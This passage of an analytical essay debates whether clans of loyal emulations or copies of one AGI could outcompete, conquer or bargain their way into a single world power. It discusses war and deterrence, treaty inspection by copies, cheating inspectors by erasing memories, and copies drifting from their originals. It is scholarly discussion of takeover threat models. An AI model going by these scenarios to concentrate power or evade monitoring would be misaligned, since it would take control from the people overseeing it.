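Hanson thinks that ordinary contracts would provide most of what Shulman wants from devotion. Before an emulation copies itself, it agrees to the terms each copy will live under. Each copy starts with certain resources, and its life ends when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson compares this to farmers, who long faced starvation if their land did not produce enough. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to prevent other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules within a clan would take little extra effort. This would select somewhat for emulations that accept such terms peacefully, but probably much less than a superorganism requires.

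*Boost For Being Best* led to an argument about whether these contracts would hold. In the post, Hanson argues that the best clan at a job can charge more than its running costs, by up to the difference between its productivity and the next clan's. He estimates that this would give its members about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day, even if the clans compete fiercely. But the clan has to stop its members from undercutting one another. Hanson says that clans that can't do this fail to recover what they spend on training and marketing, and so disappear.

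In the comments on Overcoming Bias, a reader asked why a copy would respect the agreed wage if the alternative was deletion. A lawyer in the clan that holds its fee at $30.50 could, for instance, offer to work for $20 and still pay the $1 rent on her computer. One such defector would be enough to break the agreement, because she could copy herself and take the clan's customers. The reader could not see what penalty would deter someone who was about to die anyway. Hanson answered that the clan pays for a member's training in return for a share of her wages. He wrote that this is a contract and "it is enforced", and that clans without such contracts go bankrupt.

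In his answer, Hanson explains why the surviving clans must have some way to hold their members to the bargain, but not why they would use a contract. If courts could not catch runaway copies, the survivors would be clans whose members did not want to run away, which is much closer to Shulman's prediction. But a runaway would need a computer and paying customers, and the authorities could inspect both. Hanson expects surveillance and tiny identity tags to make property easier to protect, though he thinks a worldwide limit on copying would be hard to police. Contracts might therefore work well within one city but fail wherever a neighbouring city welcomed runaways.

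In another exchange in the comments, Hanson wrote that a clan is the best case for an organization that its members can effectively control, because they are so similar. A reader answered that similar members could still have opposed interests. If an important new technology appeared, the cheapest way for a clan to learn it might be to train one member, switch off all the others and make new copies of that member. Members with an ordinary wish to survive would vote against this, so the reader thought that the most efficient clans would not share control evenly. Hanson granted that it isn't obvious how clans would spend a surplus, but did not address the example. The example favours Shulman's view, since the members of a superorganism would agree to the plan.

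### The precedent of family clans

In *Cooperate or Specialize*, another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson uses history to argue that people already know how to get more cooperation than they use. Farming societies relied on extended families for production, defence and insurance. Industrial societies weakened these families because they needed people who would move to a new city, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers. The flexibility and specialization they gained were worth more than the cooperation they gave up. He expects emulation firms and cities to make the same choice and avoid relying too heavily on any one clan.

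Some evidence for this comes from China. Chen, Ma and Sinclair (2021), in *Banking on the Confucian Clan*, found that regions with historically stronger clans set up significantly fewer modern banks in the four decades after the first one opened. They tested the idea that clans and financial markets are substitutes, so people who can rely on kin for money have less need of institutions that serve strangers.

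The research Hanson himself quotes in *Beware Extended Family* is more mixed. One study, of 1,141 small American companies, suggests that agency problems may be less serious in family firms. Another, of 124 changes of management in family-controlled Canadian firms, found that share prices fell by 3.2 percent when a relative took over but did not fall significantly when someone else took over. Plausibly, families gain from trust but lose when they have to choose their managers from a small pool of relatives.

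A copy clan would share only some of these disadvantages. It could send a worker to another city as fast as it could transmit a file, and it would never have to promote an incompetent relative. It might still give its own members jobs that outsiders could do better, which is Hanson's specialization objection. Hanson's historical argument also depends on governments and firms strong enough to restrain clans. If clans grew powerful before such institutions existed, a mixed economy might not emerge even though it would be richer.

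Loyal groups can also do great harm to their own members. *The Costs and Benefits of Clan Culture* compares Chinese counties with stronger and weaker clans. When the state forced farmers to hand over their livestock for little compensation in 1955–56, the resulting loss of animals was much smaller where clans were strong. But more people died in those areas during the famine of 1959–61. The researchers suggest that kinship can serve as a means of elite control as well as cooperation. A superorganism would be open to the same abuse if the copies in charge drifted from the common goal and the rest kept obeying them.

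## From large clans to a single world power

A clan can be very large and still be one power among many. In the earlier example, a clan that eliminated 90 percent of its coordination cost did best with about 566,000 workers. An economy with a billion workers would have room for more than 1,700 clans of that size. To become a singleton, one of them would have to outgrow the rest, defeat them, or join them in an enforceable agreement.

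No organization is close to this today. Hadshar (2025) notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Bostrom concedes in a note that the size of the long trend toward larger political units depends on how one measures it. A hunter-gatherer tribe might have had a hundred members, while the largest states have more than a billion, about ten million times as many. But that tribe might have included as much as a thousandth of everyone then alive, so the largest political unit's share of world population may have grown only about a hundredfold. Bostrom thinks the share is the better measure here, since copying could make the population explode.

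### Outgrowing the rest

Shulman applies the growth argument mainly to countries. If only one country allowed self-sacrificing emulations, it could soon have most of the world's economic and military power, and with a large enough lead it could disarm everyone else.

How soon depends on the size of the advantage. Let a be the time in which the leading country doubles its output and b the time in which the rest of the world does. If R is the leader's output divided by everyone else's, then after a time t

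R(t) = R(0) · 2^(t/a − t/b).

With the earlier doubling times of four and five weeks, R doubles every 20 weeks. A country that began with 1 percent of world output would have 90 percent in a little under four years. If it grew only 3 percent faster than the others, the same rise would take about 26 years. When output doubles every month, that is plenty of time for other countries to change their laws or copy the leader's methods.

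Shulman expects that some countries would let in superorganisms. But if every country does, none gains a lead over the others. He concludes only that competition would tend to leave superorganisms predominant unless a singleton already existed to prevent it. This is weaker than claiming that one superorganism would defeat the others.

A state built on a clan would be hard to overthrow from within. It could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of short-lived copies of one tested emulation. Shulman imagines one such copy for every other resident. Bostrom quotes this passage and adds that the first effect would probably be to consolidate power and possibly to concentrate it in fewer hands. Staffing the state this way would deal with internal threats to a singleton's supremacy, but foreign rivals could do the same at home.

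### War

Shulman also thinks that superorganisms would be harder to deter. He imagines two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of emulations that care about their own survival. Either could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. This would be a disaster for the self-concerned emulations, since each would face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism deletes and replaces its members every day, so it would see the loss as routine. It could use captured resources to build new hardware and fill it with new copies. Growing back from a tenth of its former size takes about 3.3 doublings, or 13 weeks if it doubles every four weeks.

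Bostrom makes a similar argument about digital minds in general. Threatening to kill nine tenths of an aggressor's population is not much of a deterrent if the aggressor can restore them from backups. Ordinary emulations with good backups would lose only their memories since the last save, so self-sacrifice may matter less here than Shulman suggests. Backups would also protect the defender, because a surprise attack would not destroy it completely if it had hidden copies of its people abroad.

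Shulman's example also leaves out the other powers. In a world of ten equal powers, an attacker that had just lost nine tenths of its population would be much weaker than any of the eight that stayed out of the war, and any of them could attack it during the 13 weeks it needed to recover. The argument works best when only two powers are left, which requires something else to have already eliminated most of the competition.

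If both remaining powers were superorganisms, neither could rely on the other's fear of casualties. Each would have a reason to strike first, but also a strong reason to seek a treaty.

### Agreement

Bostrom thinks rivals in such a world could gain a lot by cooperating. They could avoid wars and arms races, develop more advanced machine intelligence slowly enough to test it, and guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living. Governments already forgo many such gains because they cannot be sure others will comply. Two nuclear powers might both be better off without their bombs, but each would have to let in inspectors, who might steal secrets and might still miss a hidden weapon.

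Shulman proposes a way to inspect without giving away secrets. Suppose a different clan governs each of two hostile states. Each inspection team would include copies from both clans, running inside a program that protected them from tampering and whose code anyone could examine. All of them would see the same sensor readings, and each could independently alert the world to a violation. The team could send only public messages too short to hide a code. Its members would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so they would forget what they had learned about the other side's defences. Any number of clans could join the arrangement, and Shulman suggests that on a large enough scale it would produce a global singleton.

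Bostrom is less sure that monitoring would become cheaper. Digital minds could design a weapon with little physical trace, and encryption could hide the work. Reliable lie detectors would help, but a leader could order her subordinates to cheat without telling her, then erase her memory of the order. To prevent this, states would have to submit to regular testing before anyone could arrange such a trick. Shulman's teams would test every citizen as well as the leaders, which makes the trick harder, but the teams would need access to every computer where someone might be hiding.

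Catching a treaty violator may not be enough if the violation gives it a decisive military advantage. Bostrom suggests that the parties could create an independent agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against any of them, and jointly oversee the design of its motives. An agency that could enforce the treaty even where vital security interests were at stake would in effect be a singleton.

The parties would still have to divide the gains. Bostrom gives the example of two people who could make a dollar by cooperating but each insist on sixty cents, so neither gets anything. Machine intelligences might be able to bind themselves to a bargaining position and prove to others that they had done so. If one commits itself to rejecting any deal that gives it less than 99 percent of the gains, and the deal requires its participation, the others must accept 1 percent or get nothing. The others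 could protect themselves by committing to refuse unfair offers, but they would have to do so first. If both sides commit to incompatible demands, the deal fails.

Bostrom hopes that the parties would settle on some obvious standard of fairness, and sees no clear reason why bargaining should long delay any agreement they are going to reach. If they failed to agree, they might fight until one coalition won, or fight forever, in which case no singleton would form. Loyalty within each clan removes quarrels among its members, but it does not help resolve conflicts between clans, which still want different things.

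### A second transition

Bostrom's other route does not require superorganisms. After emulations have replaced human workers, some of them will do research and may invent an artificial intelligence that can improve itself, which would be a second transition. Suppose two projects develop emulations three days apart, a gap too short to be decisive at the time. If emulated researchers then work a thousand times as fast as human ones, that lead is worth about eight years of research at the human pace. The leader could finish the new AI and use it to take control before its rival had one.

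This would not happen if technology also spread a thousand times as fast, since the rival would have stolen or copied the invention by then. The outcome depends on how suddenly the new technology arrives compared with everything else happening at the time. A clan of loyal copies might keep its secrets better than an ordinary company, and so hold its lead longer, but a company with good security could win in the same way.

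### From somewhat larger to worldwide

Hanson expects shared values to make organizations only somewhat larger. In a postscript to *Shulman On Superorgs*, he concedes that all the workers who do some range of tasks might well be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that they would coordinate a bit better as a result. The size of such a group depends on how many tasks the same training is good for. He sees no particular reason for this to lead to much more coordination on a larger scale.

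This is a good objection to the idea that a clan would grow until it included everyone. It is a weaker objection to a singleton arising through war, treaties or a second transition, because a singleton does not have to be an efficient organization. A clan with a decisive weapon could dominate the world while thousands of separate firms went on producing its goods.

Competition law might also stop clans from growing. One reader of Hanson's post complained in an online discussion that neither Hanson nor Shulman had considered an authority that would block mergers and break up any unified system before it became too large. Another replied that an authority able to do this despite any local challenge would itself be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, and the first reader agreed. National authorities would not be singletons, but they could restrain only the clans within their own borders.

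### Copies of an AI

In 2019, Dai applied the argument about agency problems and size to companies staffed by copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He saw no reason an economy would not be most efficient with one AGI controlling everything.

Part of the gain would come from mergers between monopolies in different industries. Suppose one company is the only maker of a chip, which costs $20 to produce, and another is the only maker of computers. Each computer needs one chip and costs nothing else to build. If customers buy 100 − p computers at a price of p dollars, the chip maker does best by charging $60 for a chip, and the computer maker then does best by charging $80 for a computer. Customers buy 20 computers, and the two companies make a combined profit of $1,200. A merged company would charge $60, sell 40 computers and make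 $1,600, so both the owners and the customers would be better off.

Separate owners could try to get the same result by contract, but each has an incentive to mislead the other about its costs. Dai argues that copies of a single AGI could ask one another and get honest answers. However, the merger helps only because both companies were monopolies. Where many clans compete and prices are already close to cost, merging would produce little gain of this kind.

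Dai expects some countries to foresee this. They might nationalize all their productive resources and put them under one AGI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader or a small group, and so out-compete countries that refused. Rohin Shah thought the law would stop private companies from growing this way and that governments were the greater danger. Dai replied that countries limit the size of companies partly because giant ones make an economy less efficient. If AGI-run companies avoided this inefficiency, competition between countries would weaken the case for these limits, though fear of concentrated power would still support them in some places.

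Shah then asked why a less efficient country should disappear, since a company that keeps losing money closes but a country can grow slowly for centuries. Dai answered that a slow-growing country would lose bargaining power and eventually have little say in how the universe turned out. He recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs, although he admitted that this episode is also a warning against predicting the future from theory. Shah agreed that direct military competition would push countries toward centralization but still doubted that economic competition alone would. Dai's argument is therefore much stronger if slower-growing countries have reason to fear an attack.

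Another objection is that every country could make the same change. According to *New 80k problem profile*, a post summarizing Hadshar's article, some people might become so rich that they "simply outgrow the rest of the world". A reader suggested that Dai's argument was the most important reason to expect economic dominance. Hadshar replied that economies of scale would lead to extreme concentration only if one side also had a large lead in capability. If several countries have similarly powerful AI, each can work out that it would do best to run everything with a single system, and there is no reason for one of them to dominate. Relying on a single system might also make a country less inventive, and one flaw could affect every copy at once.

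Likewise, if any emulation clan can adopt the methods that make a superorganism productive, the result is several very large clans. Shulman's best available answer is that rivals could not copy improvements that work only on one clan's emulation. No one knows how large a lead this would produce.

### Whether separate minds would survive

The AI researcher Beren Millidge asks in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of a talk, why the ancient Egyptians never conquered the world. Each conquest brings in resources for the next, so an early lead should have kept growing. But a pharaoh has to rely on generals, who may seize the throne, and officials, who may keep the taxes. An AI could send an exact copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Millidge suggests that minds might then combine into much larger ones, as single cells once combined to form animals,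 and that at some point it might be better to join the largest mind than to stay outside. Millidge considers a singleton very possible on this path and thinks it would be irreversible.

The same talk gives a reason to doubt this. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has displaced the rest. When one species becomes very successful, others gain more from evolving ways to counter it, and its advantage shrinks. Agents that plan ahead can do this by forming coalitions. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* distinguishes between being more powerful than any single rival and being more powerful than all rivals combined. A clan with 30 percent of the world's military strength might be twice as strong as any rival and still lose to three of them acting together. Easy coordination would also make such an alliance easier to hold together.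 But an alliance permanent enough to suppress every challenger would itself be a singleton.

Millidge argues elsewhere that the outcome depends on whether one large mind can reproduce internally everything independent minds offer one another. It could create specialists for every task, like liver or brain cells in a body. If these specialists did as well as outsiders, there would be no economic reason for outsiders to exist. But some independent minds would survive even strong competition if they explored ideas the large mind would never have tried. The same question applies on a smaller scale to Hanson's argument for specialized firms.

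Distance also limits how far a single mind could extend. Sending a message to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, and getting a reply would take more than eight years, so any copy sent there would have to act on its own. Over time its values might drift until it began to reproduce for its own purposes, which Millidge compares to cancer. Distance would not protect anyone in the solar system, where messages reach even the outer planets within hours. Shulman likewise expects that emulations would have to form a singleton before they spread through space, because forming one afterwards would no longer be feasible.

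### What a singleton would do with its power

Shulman thinks that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form, which would make it more likely that one with bad values takes over. But they would also make it easier to escape the danger of unlimited competition.

At Malthusian wages, clans would be under pressure to adopt any change to their software that raised output, even if it might drive the emulations insane or alter their values. After enough such changes, there might be nothing left that earlier generations cared about. Competition to settle space could be just as wasteful if the winners were those who used nearly all the resources they found to travel faster. A singleton could stop both, and Shulman expects emulations would try to create one for this reason.

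But the loyal police who enforced these limits could enforce almost anything. Shulman says they could ban weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal democratic constitution, but could also maintain a permanent totalitarian state. In his essay on the singleton, Bostrom points out that a badly governed country today may lose ground to better ones, its people may leave, and reformers can point to more successful examples abroad. None of these checks would exist under a bad singleton. Its opponents also could not hope to win over the police if every officer were reset to the same saved state after each shift.

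The way a singleton forms might affect its values. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Millidge argues that a large mind that grew by persuading others to join would have to offer values they could all accept. A mind that grew by conquest would not need their agreement. A treaty falls between the two, because the first party to commit itself might get 99 percent of the gains, and anyone too weak to threaten the deal might get nothing.

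The length of the competition beforehand also matters, because a singleton that formed late might preserve the values of emulations that competition had already made inhuman. Shulman therefore suggests choosing, testing and training the first emulations to be benevolent, so that the superorganisms descended from them would be too. But he also expects employers to look for productive people who don't mind being deleted, and such people aren't necessarily benevolent.
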